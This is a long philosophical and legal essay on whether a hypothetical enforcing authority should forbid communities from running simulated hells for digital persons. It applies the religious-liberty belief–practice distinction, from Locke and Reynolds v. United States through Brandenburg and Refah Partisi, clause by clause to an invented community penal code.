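# Religious exemptions, the belief–practice distinction and community penal codes for digital persons

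## The question and its setting

A religious exemption is permission to do, for religious reasons, what a law forbids everyone else. Courts that hear claims for exemption usually start from the belief–practice distinction, the rule that the law protects belief without limit but may regulate conduct that springs from belief. So far they have applied it to what humans do to humans and animals, in disputes over marriage, schooling, drugs and sacrifice. Computing may bring a harder case. Suppose a community sincerely teaches that certain wrongdoers deserve torment, and it owns machines that can run minds. It could then inflict the torment itself instead of leaving it to God or an afterlife. Should anyone stop the community, and if so, what exactly should they forbid?

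The victims would be digital persons, minds that run on computers and can suffer and have interests. Some might be copies of humans, others entirely new. In *Computing hell* (Physics Today, 2013), Charles Day put the human brain at about a hundred billion neurons and a quadrillion connections, and judged that the technology of the time could store a map of that size but could not yet make one. Entirely new minds would not need such a map. A simulated hell is a computed environment that someone builds to make digital persons suffer as punishment. Whether a given figure in a simulation suffers at all is a separate and difficult question. Day's essay opens with Denis the Carthusian, a fifteenth-century theologian who could only ask his readers to imagine a naked man lying in a glowing stove with no hope of release.

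A community penal code is a community's own rules on what counts as an offence, how to judge it and what the offender deserves. It may aim to deter crime, reform offenders or keep dangerous people away from others. It may also rest on retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that giving them what they deserve is good in itself. Retributivism is easiest to see in punishments that go beyond what the other aims can justify, such as prison sentences longer than a human life. *Punishment after Life* (Aharoni, Nahmias and colleagues, 2024) notes that these deter and incapacitate no better than a single life sentence. Death cuts such sentences short, but a digital person need not die, so a community that thinks some crimes deserve endless suffering could come much closer to inflicting it.

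Finally, the enforcer is a hypothetical authority, most simply imagined as a superintelligent system, that enforces a few common rules on all communities and leaves the rest to them. A human government often tolerates a cruel practice abroad because stopping it would take too many lives or resources. The enforcer is powerful enough that it would seldom have that excuse, which leaves the simpler problem of what it ought to forbid.

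### Voluntary communities under a thin authority

The philosopher Robert Nozick described the best-known world of this kind in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Picasso and some thirty others, and thinks no single kind of life would be best for all of them. He therefore describes a framework in which any group may found a community on whatever pattern it likes, but must persuade people to join and stay voluntarily. A community's rules may be much stricter than a libertarian state could justify. It may ban books, regulate sex or make everyone share equally, and it need not let dissenters opt out of its rules while remaining members.

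The central authority in Nozick's framework has a small role. It stops communities from invading one another or seizing each other's people and goods, and it settles conflicts they cannot settle peacefully. Everyone also keeps certain rights, whose boundaries others may not cross without consent. Nozick left open what form the authority should take and said almost nothing about who would control it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he still held in 2001 that a society may coercively demand only "the ethics of respect", meaning a set of negative rights, or rights against interference.

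Nozick's framework only partly settles how to treat a penal code that prescribes torment. The authority may clearly stop a community from capturing an outsider and torturing him. It is much less clear whether the authority may protect a member who joined knowing the code, because Nozick lets people contract into restrictions that no government could impose on them. His framework also does not settle whether a mind on a computer has rights.

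Nozick reaches the framework through a thought experiment in which each person imagines a world and its inhabitants, who may then leave for worlds they imagine themselves. He noticed that the creator could imagine inhabitants who want above all to live in that very world, even as abject slaves, so that nobody would leave. He therefore added the condition that the creator may not describe the inhabitants in a way that, as far as he knows, implies they would want to stay. He needed this condition less in the actual world, where we cannot create all the people we would like to have. But a community with digital persons could come close to doing so by making new minds who are convinced from their first moment that they deserve the fire, and Nozick's condition would then have to become an actual law.

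The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander drew a livelier version of the same world in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), from Slate Star Codex Abridged. A wizard reveals an unknown chain of islands and gives a ship to any group of like-minded people large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians found one community, Objectivists another, and people who badly want to lose weight a third. A united government called UniGov keeps the peace among them. Its powers go somewhat beyond those of Nozick's authority:

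- It bans war between communities and stops harms that cross borders, such as carbon emissions.
- It protects each community from media that the community wants to keep out.
- It gives a free ticket to anyone who wishes to leave, and destroys any community that holds people back.
- It enforces strict laws on child-rearing and has its own teachers tell every child about the other communities.
- It taxes people who raise their children in a high-tax community and then move away to avoid paying for anyone else's.

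Alexander's essay has no rule against cruel punishment. A charter may install an absolute monarch, and in one of the essay's jokes a community throws flag-burners out to the wolves. The closest remedy is the free ticket out, which a prisoner in a simulated hell would surely request. Read literally, though, that rule would also let every ordinary prisoner leave, and Alexander does not discuss convicts. A right to leave is also a weak safeguard for a mind whose captors control the machine it runs on.

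Alexander keeps the list short to avoid relying on a loose principle of harm. A strict principle lets a government act against violence and theft, while a loose one lets it act against anything that weakens the moral fabric of society. Under the loose principle, every faction can present what it dislikes as a harm, and factions go back to trying to suppress one another. An enforcer that outlawed the teaching of hell because it might make people crueller would be applying the loose principle. Tormenting a digital person is direct violence against somebody, so the strict principle covers it. I think a thin authority could add a rule against the torment and remain thin, so long as the rule did not also ban preaching about hell.

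### How many people would build a hell

Belief in hell is common. Christianity has about 2.4 billion followers and Islam about 2 billion, and the scriptures of both describe hell at length. Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologica* teaches that the blessed see the sufferings of the damned perfectly, and in the Quran (4:56) God renews the skin of the burned so that they keep tasting the punishment. Many believers interpret such passages mildly, and Christian universalists expect God to save everyone in the end. Both religions also hold that only God may pass this judgment, so most theologians would probably call a man-made hell blasphemy. The number of people who believe in hell is therefore weak evidence of how many would build one.

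David Althaus and co-authors asked that question directly in an online survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, published in 2026. Respondents rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that if hell did not exist, or stopped existing, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The second was that the respondent would, if able, create "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever". The third was that the world should have such a system.

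Althaus and co-authors used two further questions to test whether respondents meant their answers. One asked how long the most evil people should endure extreme, unbearable pain, with eleven options from "Not at all" to "Forever". The other asked what proportion of all people deserve unbearable pain forever. Respondents counted as consistent if they scored at least 5 on a statement, chose "Forever", and put the proportion at 1% or more.

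The analysis included only 1,084 of the 3,082 respondents. To be included, respondents had to pass two attention checks, say they had answered completely honestly and give a valid age. The last filter removed anyone whose figures for the share of people who deserve extremely happy lives and the share who deserve endless pain added up to more than 110%.

| Statement | Consistent: US, UK, Pakistan | Consistent: China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | Agreed with the statement alone: US, UK | Agreed with the statement alone: China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
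|---|---|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% | 18–20% | 51–57% |
| I would create the system | 7–11% | 16–23% | 15% | 35–52% |
| We should have the system | 8–11% | 19–24% | 13–18% | 39–53% |

The gap between the two halves of the table is a reason for caution about the data. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that we should create hell, 25% agreed and also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions. Only 13% of the Pakistani sample had passed the filters. In China, a quarter of respondents before filtering said that at least 58% of humanity deserves endless unbearable pain. After filtering, a quarter said that at least 10% does, which suggests that many people had answered carelessly.

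Carelessness probably does not explain everything. Someone who answered at random would pass the consistency test about 4% of the time (three chances in seven of agreeing, times one in eleven of choosing "Forever"), and the reported figures are well above that. But careless people rarely answer at random, and someone who agreed with everything and always picked the last option would pass unless another check caught him. The consistent share hardly changed when Althaus and co-authors dropped the attention checks, and answers in a stricter sample of 748 people were only somewhat less retributive. No filter can make the samples representative. Among the Americans, 39% of those from one recruitment panel were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% from another.

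The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, and the differences between countries are even less so. But a minority large enough to matter seems to endorse endless torment even when asked in several ways, and it includes people without a religion, since most Chinese are atheist or agnostic. Answering a questionnaire is much easier than building a hell. Althaus and co-authors observe that powerful AI could narrow this difference, because a person might only have to state a wish and a machine would carry it out.

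### The case for hells, in fiction and in earnest

Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010) sets this dispute among galactic civilisations that can record minds and run them in virtual afterlives. Hibbert (2012) explains in a review that because so many societies had a hell in their religion, many built one once people began to move into simulations, and sentenced offenders to time there. Two researchers, Prin and Chay, break into their own species' hell to bring out testimony against what the Strange Horizons reviewer calls the barbarity of the custom. Meanwhile, supporters and opponents of the hells agree to fight a simulated war and abide by its result, but the opponents break the agreement when they are close to defeat.

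The novel's defenders of hell argue mainly from deterrence. SciFi Bloggers' review of *Surface Detail* quotes one politician who holds that people need hell to "keep us from behaving like mere beasts in existence", and the reviewer wanted a better argument. *The devil is in the surface detail* (2010), on the blog It Doesn't Have To Be Right…, complained that Banks had rigged the debate by showing the hells in all their horror and giving their defender only bluster. Deterrence alone requires the living to believe the threat, but it doesn't require anyone to actually burn. A sincere retributivist doesn't need the deterrence argument, because he thinks the wrongdoer deserves the pain, and crime statistics will not move him. The complaint is fair because Banks gives little room to this opponent, whom the enforcer will find hardest to answer.

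Philosophers have seriously discussed milder versions without any theology. After Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old, died of violence and neglect, his mother and stepfather received minimum terms of thirty years. Rebecca Roache called the sentence laughably inadequate and listed technologies that might make punishment more severe, such as uploading prisoners' minds and simulating hundreds of years of hard labour in a short time. On the blog Practical Ethics, Luke Davies replied that this would be torture, because the psychological damage would be real even without bodily harm. (Anders Sandberg, who was working on a paper with Roache, objected that her views were quite different from the way Davies and the press presented them.) Davies also admitted that he had no principle to separate a severe but fair punishment from torture. An enforcer would need such a principle, or at least a workable rule.

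### Two demands on the enforcer

The enforcer has to respect doctrine. People join these communities to live by their own convictions, many of which concern justice and what sinners deserve. If the enforcer ruled on whether hell exists or who belongs there, it would become another sect, far stronger than the rest. People who hold a value sacred also tend to treat any compromise over it as betrayal, so attacking the doctrine could make a community that only preaches torment determined to carry it out.

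The enforcer also has to protect persons. A digital person in a simulated hell suffers just as much when the jailer's religious belief is sincere. The enforcer cannot defer to the community in such a case, because the harm would fall on the prisoner, who may never have shared the faith.

Religious-liberty law is the obvious source of experience because its judges have had to meet both demands at once. Since *Reynolds v. United States* (1879), which upheld a Mormon's conviction for polygamy, American courts have heard claimants whose sincerity they often did not doubt and whose theology they were not entitled to judge. They have had to ask whether a law singles out one faith, whether it excuses the same harm when people cause it for secular reasons, how weighty the state's purpose must be, and whether a milder measure would achieve it. Other legal systems let religious or indigenous courts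 operate but forbid them certain penalties. Alexander takes religious freedom as his model of a neutral rule because it lets Catholics and Protestants live together without settling which of them is right.

This case law is an imperfect fit for digital persons. The judges could assume that the victim was a person and that death would end even the worst punishment, and they worked for states that ran their own prisons. Much of this law also gives religious reasons a standing that it denies to secular ones, but the survey suggests that some of the people who would build a hell have no religion. The enforcer would have to decide whether an atheist who wants to see the wicked burn forever may ask for the same hearing as a believer.

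## Where the belief–practice distinction comes from

American judges took the belief–practice distinction from Thomas Jefferson, who had studied it in the work of the English philosopher John Locke. Locke worked out his theory of toleration during exile in the Dutch Republic, while European rulers still used prison and soldiers to control which church their subjects belonged to.

### Locke's calf

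Locke wrote in his *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) that people form a state to protect their civil interests, which he listed as life, liberty, health, "indolency of body" (freedom from pain) and possessions. He gave three reasons why saving souls is not the state's job. First, God never gave rulers that task, and the people could not, because nobody can let someone else choose what they believe. Second, the only tool special to rulers is force, which changes what people profess but not what they think. Third, even if force could change minds, rulers disagree about religion, so people's eternal happiness would depend on where they were born.

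Locke's argument that force cannot change beliefs is probably the weakest of the three. Jonas Proast, an Oxford chaplain, soon replied that penalties can at least push people to consider arguments they have ignored, and Locke wrote three further defences in response. The argument is weaker still for digital persons, since whoever controls the machine may be able to rewrite a belief directly. An enforcer that left doctrine alone only because coercion fails would then lose its reason for doing so. The other two arguments hold up better. Power over minds does not bring authority over them, and an enforcer could still be wrong about God, though a superintelligent one might fairly claim to be wrong less often than human rulers.

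Locke applies his theory to religious ceremonies. Meliboeus may kill his own calf at home and burn any part of it he likes, because this injures nobody, so he may do the same at a religious meeting. If disease had killed much of the country's cattle, the ruler could forbid all slaughter for a while, and worshippers would have to obey like everyone else, because the law would concern the supply of cattle and not the sacrifice. A congregation may not sacrifice infants, because nobody may kill an infant in a private house either. The law must therefore allow in a rite whatever it allows in ordinary life, and it may forbid in a rite whatever it forbids in ordinary life to prevent harm.

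This rule protects much ritual but allows no exemptions. Locke held that someone whose conscience condemns what a valid law commands should refuse to do it and accept the punishment, because a person's private judgment of a law made for the public good does not "deserve a dispensation". The duty to obey lapses only when rulers go beyond their office, for instance by ordering people to join a strange church.

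Locke also gave belief less protection than his successors did. He thought rulers must not forbid speculative opinions, which require only assent. A Catholic who believes that the bread is the body of Christ does his neighbour no harm. But Locke refused toleration to sects that claim special privileges over outsiders, such as a right to break promises made to heretics. He also refused it to people who will not teach toleration, to churches whose members serve a foreign prince, and to atheists, whose oaths he did not trust. An enforcer that adopted all of Locke's exclusions would turn away the atheist who wants the wicked to burn forever, simply for being an atheist.

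Locke held that a church may exhort, admonish and expel its members but may not use force, because force belongs to the ruler. Taken alone, this would rule out every community penal code that goes further than expulsion. But Locke was thinking of churches inside a state that did the punishing, and some of the communities in Nozick's or Alexander's scheme would be both church and state. He knew of one such case, ancient Israel, where God was the lawgiver and a citizen who worshipped idols therefore committed treason. He wrote that if anyone could show him a commonwealth founded that way in his own day, he would grant that its religious laws were part of its civil law and that its government should enforce them. He argued that no Christian commonwealth of that kind exists, because Christ founded no state. An enforcer could hardly rely on this argument, since a community might write exactly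 such a charter, and it might not be Christian.

### Jefferson and George Reynolds

Jefferson gave the distinction the wording that lawyers still quote. In the preamble to his Virginia statute for religious freedom, he called it a dangerous fallacy to let officials restrain opinions they suspect of having bad effects. Government has time enough to step in, he wrote, when principles "break out into overt acts against peace and good order". In 1802, as president, he told a Baptist association in Danbury, Connecticut, that the "legitimate" powers of government "reach actions only, and not opinions". The printed edition that later reached the Supreme Court had "legislative" instead. His own word is more useful here because it also covers judges and police, and an enforcer would be legislator, judge and police at once.

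The case that brought his words into constitutional law began in the Utah Territory. George Reynolds belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose members outsiders called Mormons. He married Mary Ann Tuddenham and later, while she was still living, Amelia Jane Schofield. Federal law punished bigamy in the territories with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $500. Lombardi (2024) writes in *Reynolds Revisited* that the church paid for Reynolds's defence to test whether the government could punish a practice that Mormons sincerely believed God required.

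In *Reynolds v. United States* (1879), Chief Justice Morrison Waite set out what Reynolds had proved at his trial. His church taught that male members had a duty to practise polygamy when circumstances allowed. Members believed that God had commanded it in a revelation to Joseph Smith, the church's founder, and that the penalty for refusing was "damnation in the life to come". Reynolds had permission from the church authorities, and one of them had performed the marriage ceremony.

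Reynolds asked the judge to tell the jury that they must find him not guilty if he had married again because he believed it was his religious duty. The judge refused and told the jury that a man who deliberately marries again while his first wife is alive legally has criminal intent, even if he thinks he is doing right. The jury convicted him. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's statement of the case in *Reynolds v. United States*, he was sentenced to a $500 fine and two years of imprisonment at hard labour. The Supreme Court later removed the hard labour because the statute did not authorise it.

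The Court was unanimous on the religious question. The Constitution does not define "religion", so Waite turned to the history of its adoption. Virginia's legislators had considered a bill in 1784 to provide for teachers of Christianity. James Madison wrote a widely signed protest, the bill failed, and the legislature passed Jefferson's statute on religious freedom instead. From this and the Danbury letter, Waite concluded that the First Amendment left Congress no power over "mere opinion" but let it regulate actions that violated social duties or subverted good order. He argued that polygamy was such an action because English law had long treated it as an offence and every American state had punished it. Virginia had made it a capital crime in 1788, after passing Jefferson's statute.

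The remaining question was whether believers should be excused from a valid law. If they were, Waite reasoned, a man who took two wives without a religious motive would go to prison while a Mormon who did the same would go free. He asked whether a government would have to allow human sacrifice if someone thought it a necessary part of worship, or let a widow burn herself on her husband's funeral pyre if she thought it her duty. Excusing such practices, he wrote, would place religious doctrine above the law of the land and "permit every citizen to become a law unto himself", leaving government to exist only in name.

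The argument against letting believers make their own law is strong, and an enforcer could use it almost unchanged. If sincerity excused the jailers of a simulated hell, the ban on running one would bind only people who did not believe in such hells. Waite's examples are less helpful. A human sacrifice may have an unwilling victim, while the widow burns herself, and neither act has much in common with a marriage among three adults. He needed a separate account of the harm polygamy does.

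Waite's account of the harm was poor. He cited the political theorist Francis Lieber for the view that polygamy leads to patriarchy and fetters large communities in "stationary despotism". Empire and American Religion's *Reynolds v. United States* includes the passage Waite was paraphrasing, in which Lieber explains why the white race is politically superior to all others. In the same part of the opinion, which was supposed to establish harm, Waite wrote that polygamy was almost exclusively a feature of Asian and African life. A court can correctly distinguish opinion from action and still rely on its own prejudices when it judges the action.

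### Absolute and conditional freedom

The best-known statement of the distinction comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cantwell v. Connecticut* (1940). Newton Cantwell, a Jehovah's Witness, had gone door to door in New Haven with his sons without the permit that state law required. They were also charged with inciting a breach of the peace, because two Catholics had heard a record that denounced the Catholic Church. Justice Owen Roberts wrote that the First Amendment includes the freedom to believe and the freedom to act, and that the "first is absolute but, in the nature of things, the second cannot be".

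However, the Court ruled for Cantwell and protected his religious conduct. As the Bill of Rights Institute's *Cantwell v. Connecticut* explains, the permit law failed because it let officials refuse a permit if they decided that a cause was not really religious. The Court also threw out his conviction for playing the record. The state may regulate religious conduct to protect society, but it must not "unduly infringe the protected freedom" in doing so. The historian David Sehat, quoted by the Theopolis Institute, thinks the case weakened the old distinction because it gave religious action its own constitutional claim.

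Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights (1950) makes a similar division in two paragraphs. The first gives everyone freedom of thought, conscience and religion, including the freedom to change religion and to manifest it "in worship, teaching, practice and observance". The second allows limits on manifestation, but not on inner conviction. A limit must have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society for public safety, for public order, health or morals, or for the rights and freedoms of others.

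The European Court of Human Rights first found a breach of the article in *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993). Greece had convicted Minos Kokkinakis, also a Jehovah's Witness, of proselytism after he visited a neighbour to discuss religion. The Court accepted that a state may act against improper pressure, but found that the Greek courts had not shown that he had used any.

Jefferson's statute and Article 9 of the European Convention differ over teaching, which matters a great deal to a community with a doctrine of torment. Both let a person believe that murderers deserve endless fire. Jefferson's statute treats spreading that belief as opinion and protects it until somebody acts, so the freedom to preach it is nearly complete. Article 9 lists teaching with worship and practice as a form of manifestation, so a state may restrict it for good enough reasons.

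### Whether *Reynolds* protected religious action

Most lawyers read *Reynolds v. United States* (1879) as protecting religious belief but not practice. In the First Amendment Encyclopedia's account, Reynolds was free to believe in polygamy but not to practise it, and the case made the distinction between belief and action a central principle. Lombardi, a law professor at the University of Washington, argues that this reading appeared only in the 1960s and that the judges of 1879 would not have recognised it.

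His evidence begins with the brief by Reynolds's lawyer, George Biddle. Biddle left out the First Amendment because he knew that no judge of the time would find a constitutional right to polygamy. Even the judges and scholars who favoured religious exemptions did not extend them to polygamy. In New York in 1813, for instance, a court excused a Catholic from a law that would have made him violate his church's teaching, but the judge named polygamy, wife-burning and human sacrifice as things no court could excuse. Biddle argued from criminal law, citing an 1868 English case, *Regina v. Wagstaffe*, in which a jury had acquitted a couple who prayed over their sick child instead of calling a doctor. He said that a person who acts on a divine command has no guilty mind, unless the act is wrong in itself.

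The government's lawyer replied in court that a sect of Thugs could then settle in the territories and murder with impunity. On Lombardi's reading, Waite's passage about human sacrifice repeats this reply. The passage comes after Waite has declared the statute constitutional, and soon afterwards he remarks that the law presumes people intend the natural consequences of their deliberate acts. He then distinguishes the Wagstaffes, who failed to act, from someone who knowingly commits a forbidden act. On this reading, the often-quoted lines about a "law unto himself" would concern criminal intent and not the scope of religious freedom.

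Lombardi also notes that four of the judges, Strong, Bradley, Harlan and Field, held evangelical beliefs under which a Christian must act on his faith as well as hold it. Strong had said in published lectures that Mormons had a qualified right to follow their religion, which the state could override only if the practice was plainly harmful. Waite badly wanted a unanimous opinion and needed their votes. Waite would also have had no reason to argue at such length that polygamy was harmful if the First Amendment had protected no action at all. Lombardi concludes that the Court applied a test under which a law that prevented someone from doing a religious duty was valid if a judge independently found it a reasonable way to protect the public.

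The later history fits this fairly well. In 1898 a Kansas court cited *Reynolds* while granting a believer's claim in a dispute over money left for Catholic masses. Casebooks of the 1950s described the rule as allowing government to forbid harmful religious acts. In an article of the early 1960s, Philip Kurland suggested that the opinion gave action less protection than belief, and J. Morris Clark took the idea further in 1969. Justice Douglas read the opinion as protecting only belief in 1972, but no other justice joined him. Gerald Gunther's 1975 casebook presented it the same way, citing its pages on criminal intent as proof. A majority of the Court adopted this reading in *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990).

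Lombardi makes a good case about the human-sacrifice passage, but he is less convincing about the test. The sentence that denies Congress power over opinion and leaves it free to reach harmful actions is in the constitutional part of the opinion, and it can be read either way. Waite never states the test that Lombardi finds there. The strongest evidence for it is what other judges had said elsewhere, but a judge who signs an opinion does not always write his own theory into it. Lombardi also admits that he cannot fully explain how the misreading spread. If Sehat is right that *Cantwell* broke with the past, the law was also less continuous than Lombardi claims.

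He concludes that the U.S. Supreme Court need not choose between a rule that gives religious action almost no protection and strict scrutiny, which requires a burden on religion to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The Court could return to the middle position he believes the judges of 1879 intended.

The dispute affects whether an enforcer must justify forbidding a religious practice. On the belief-only reading, it need not. If Lombardi is right, it would have to give the community independent evidence of harm, even when its law applied to everyone. A ban on tormenting digital persons would easily meet that requirement, but a ban on public shaming or compulsory fasts might not. The operator of a simulated hell would very likely use Biddle's argument about the guilty mind, saying that he had served God and felt no malice. Biddle himself would have denied him the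 defence, because he excluded acts that are wrong in themselves.

### Religions of law and ritual

Even if Lombardi is right about the history, scholars of religion still object that the distinction fits a faith centred on creed and fits badly wherever religion is mainly something people do. The anthropologist Talal Asad argued in *Genealogies of Religion* (1993) that treating religion as primarily a state of mind generalises from a modern, private form of Christianity. In *The Impossibility of Religious Freedom* (2005), Winnifred Fallers Sullivan followed a Florida lawsuit lost by Catholic, Protestant and Jewish families who had put statues and other decorations on their relatives' graves, against the cemetery's rules. In her view, American law easily recognises religion that is private, individual and believed, but has trouble with religion that people enact together. Saba Mahmood, in *Religious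 Difference in a Secular Age* (2015), examined Egyptian rulings that left Baha'is free to believe but denied their faith public recognition in the name of public order.

Locke's own text supports them. He says that true religion "consists in the inward persuasion of the mind", and his argument that force is futile depends on this. Yet he wrote that for Jews the time, place and dress of worship were part of the worship itself, while for Christians they were mere circumstances that each church could arrange as it liked. He also held that the law of Moses bound only the people who had received it. So he understood law-centred religion quite well but built his theory around religion centred on belief.

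In Reynolds, the defendant's church taught that he would be damned if he did not take a second wife. The Court left him free to believe that obeying the law would damn him, but still required him to obey it. A community that thinks God commanded the hudud, the fixed punishments of classical Islamic law such as flogging and amputation, could object to a ban on them for the same reason. Its members would not regard the punishments as an optional expression of their faith, and might well regard keeping the faith without them as disobedience.

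The best reply grants much of this but denies that it helps the jailer. Locke forbade infant sacrifice because it kills a child, and that reason would be just as good if religion consisted entirely of ritual. He also fully protects the ritual sacrifice of a calf, which is bloody and thoroughly physical. He distinguishes acts that injure someone from acts that do not. Under this distinction, a religion of law can keep most of its law, including its rules on food, dress, prayer, festivals and contracts. If a strict enough duty could create a right to hurt people, the communities with the harshest codes would gain the most power over their prisoners, some of whom may have a religion of their own.

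A community might answer that its punishments cleanse the offender, or spare him something worse after death, and so don't injure him. Locke's reply, which doesn't depend on any view about creeds, is that one man's damnation does no damage to another man's affairs, so the care of each person's salvation "belongs only to himself". The prisoner could perhaps ask for the flogging for the sake of his salvation, but his judges could not order it on his behalf.

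This reply does not remove the bias in every case. It works for infliction because there is a victim, but much less well for polygamy among willing adults or decorations on a grave, where there is no obvious victim and the believer still loses something his religion requires. An enforcer that took Asad and Sullivan seriously would be slower to forbid such practices, and it would not tell a community that its religion was intact because its members could still think what they liked.

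### What the distinction decides about a penal code

Under the belief–practice distinction, the enforcer of a community penal code may not punish a member for believing that some people deserve endless torment. It may not make him recant as a condition of a charter, or edit the belief out of a digital person who holds it. Nor may it license preachers according to whether it finds their doctrine religious, as Connecticut unsuccessfully tried to do. Teaching the doctrine is almost as well protected. An enforcer that adopted Article 9 could in principle restrict the teaching, but only by showing that the restriction was necessary to protect somebody. A general suspicion that such sermons make people crueller would not be enough.

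The distinction decides much less about conduct, because it lets government regulate actions without specifying which ones. In 1879 "good order" was broad enough to cover a marriage and a theory about race, and "morals" in Article 9 could be interpreted as broadly if applied carelessly. Locke's civil interests, which include freedom from pain, are a narrower ground for regulation. Under his rule about ordinary life, a government that let a games company torment digital persons for entertainment could not forbid a congregation to torment them for justice.

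Locke's argument assumes that we already know who counts as a person. He lets Meliboeus burn his calf because it is his property, and he forbids the sacrifice of an infant because the infant has civil interests of its own. A community that runs a mind on its own hardware could claim that the mind is its property too. Both sides would agree that what the community does to the mind is a practice, so the enforcer cannot rely on the belief–practice distinction and has to show that the mind is a person.

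## Sorting a penal code into belief, depiction and infliction

A community penal code is usually a single document that mixes creed, procedure and penalties. An enforcer that approved or rejected the whole code would either license a simulated hell or suppress a religion. The enforcer therefore has to read the code clause by clause and determine what people do when they follow each one.

The possible answers, in roughly the order a community would put its doctrine into effect, are teaching the doctrine, writing it into law, trying people, declaring them guilty, passing sentence, depicting the punishment and inflicting it. Harm does not rise steadily in this order. A trial can ruin someone's name, while depicting damnation in a play comes later but may hurt nobody. Infliction also covers a very wide range, since a small fine and endless burning are both punishments carried out on a being who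 can suffer them.

The code in the table is an invention, and so is Harrow, the community that adopts it. Harrow's members include humans and digital persons.

| Provision of Harrow's invented code | Stage | The enforcer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The wicked deserve torment without end. | Teaching | Protect |
| 2. Elders recite provision 1 to every child. | Teaching | Protect, but forbid threats against a particular child |
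| 3. A tribunal of elders tries members for grave sins and states what they deserve. | Trying, sentencing | Protect, if no penalty follows automatically |
| 4. The elders publish a register of verdicts. | Declaring guilt | Regulate |
| 5. The tribunal expels the guilty from worship. | Inflicting | Protect |
| 6. The tribunal fines the guilty. | Inflicting | Regulate |
| 7. The tribunal confines the guilty for 30 days. | Inflicting | Regulate |
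| 8. On feast days the elders run a scripted hell of 1,000 figures that feel nothing. | Depicting | Protect, if the figures really feel nothing |
| 9. The elders run another hell that holds copies of the condemned. | Inflicting | Forbid |
| 10. The elders make new minds, condemned from their first moment, to fill that hell. | Inflicting | Forbid |

### The creed and the children

Jefferson's and Locke's reasons for leaving opinions alone fully cover the creed. The recital is a harder case, because Harrow's children hear the creed before they can judge it and cannot leave as easily as adults can. But the recital is still a form of teaching, and parents of many faiths teach their children frightening things. If the enforcer sends teachers into the communities, as the government of Alexander's archipelago does, they can tell Harrow's children that the law forbids anyone to carry out the torment,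 without disputing the doctrine.

An elder who tells a particular girl that she will burn next week unless she obeys has gone beyond teaching, and so has an engineer who writes the creed directly into the mind of a digital child. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative proposals, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest restricting some kinds of mental modification, and name religious authorities among those who might pressure people into harmful ones. Harrow may not edit the belief into a digital person, for the same reason that the enforcer may not edit it out.

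### When advocacy becomes action

Long before anyone can build a hell, Harrow's elders will probably preach that somebody should. They may also vote for provisions 9 and 10 while they are still years from owning the machines. American and European judges disagree about how early a government may step in.

The American rule comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may forbid people to advocate force or lawbreaking only when their advocacy is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a Cincinnati television reporter to a rally where hooded figures, some of them armed, burned a cross. On film, the leader said that if the government went on suppressing the white race, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". Ohio fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in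 prison under a 1919 law against advocating crime or violence as a means of political reform. The Court reversed the conviction, repeating an earlier distinction between the "mere abstract teaching" that violence is morally necessary and preparing a group to commit it.

Under this test the elders may preach that Harrow ought to build a hell, but they may not urge the engineers in the control room to start the machine that night. Buying the hardware, collecting brain scans of the condemned and training operators count as preparation, which freedom of speech does little to protect.

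The incitement test also prevents a government from silencing people merely by pointing to how terrible a feared harm would be, because *Brandenburg* requires the harm to be both likely and imminent. American courts had earlier used looser tests, which Justice William Douglas reviewed in his concurrence. In a 1951 case against Communist leaders, the Supreme Court let judges weigh the gravity of the feared evil, discounted by its improbability, against the loss of free speech. Endless torment is so grave that under this formula almost any chance of it would justify suppressing a sermon, and an enforcer worried about suffering would end up banning the doctrine.

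Imminence is a less useful idea when a machine carries out the punishment. After a Klansman's speech, his listeners still have to decide to act, and the police may have time to stop them. An elder who speaks to an obedient computer has nobody to persuade. If Harrow connected its tribunal to a hell, so that entering a verdict started the sentence, pronouncing the verdict would inflict the punishment. The tribunal may say that a man deserves endless fire, but only if no person or machine in Harrow will act on it. Delay also does more harm. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. In a hell running a million times faster than a human brain, each prisoner would suffer for almost two years during every minute that the enforcer hesitated.

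European judges have let a state act much earlier. The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003). Refah became the largest party in Turkey's parliament in 1995, with 158 of 450 seats, and joined a coalition government the next year. In January 1998 Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved it as a centre of activities against secularism. Nothing in the party's constitution or coalition programme was contrary to democratic principles, so the case rested on its leaders' statements. Its chairman, Necmettin Erbakan, had told parliament in 1993 that there "must be several legal systems" and that each citizen should choose one within a framework of general principles.

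The European judges found unanimously that dissolving Refah did not breach the freedom of association. They held that a party may campaign to change the law if its means are legal and democratic and the change is compatible with democratic principles. In their view, Refah's plan to let each religious group live under its own law, with sharia for Muslims, was incompatible with those principles, and its leaders had not ruled out force. They added that a state need not wait for such a party to take power if the danger is sufficiently established and imminent. "Imminent" is much looser here than in the American test, since the judges relied partly on a poll suggesting that Refah might win 67% of the vote in an election about four years away.

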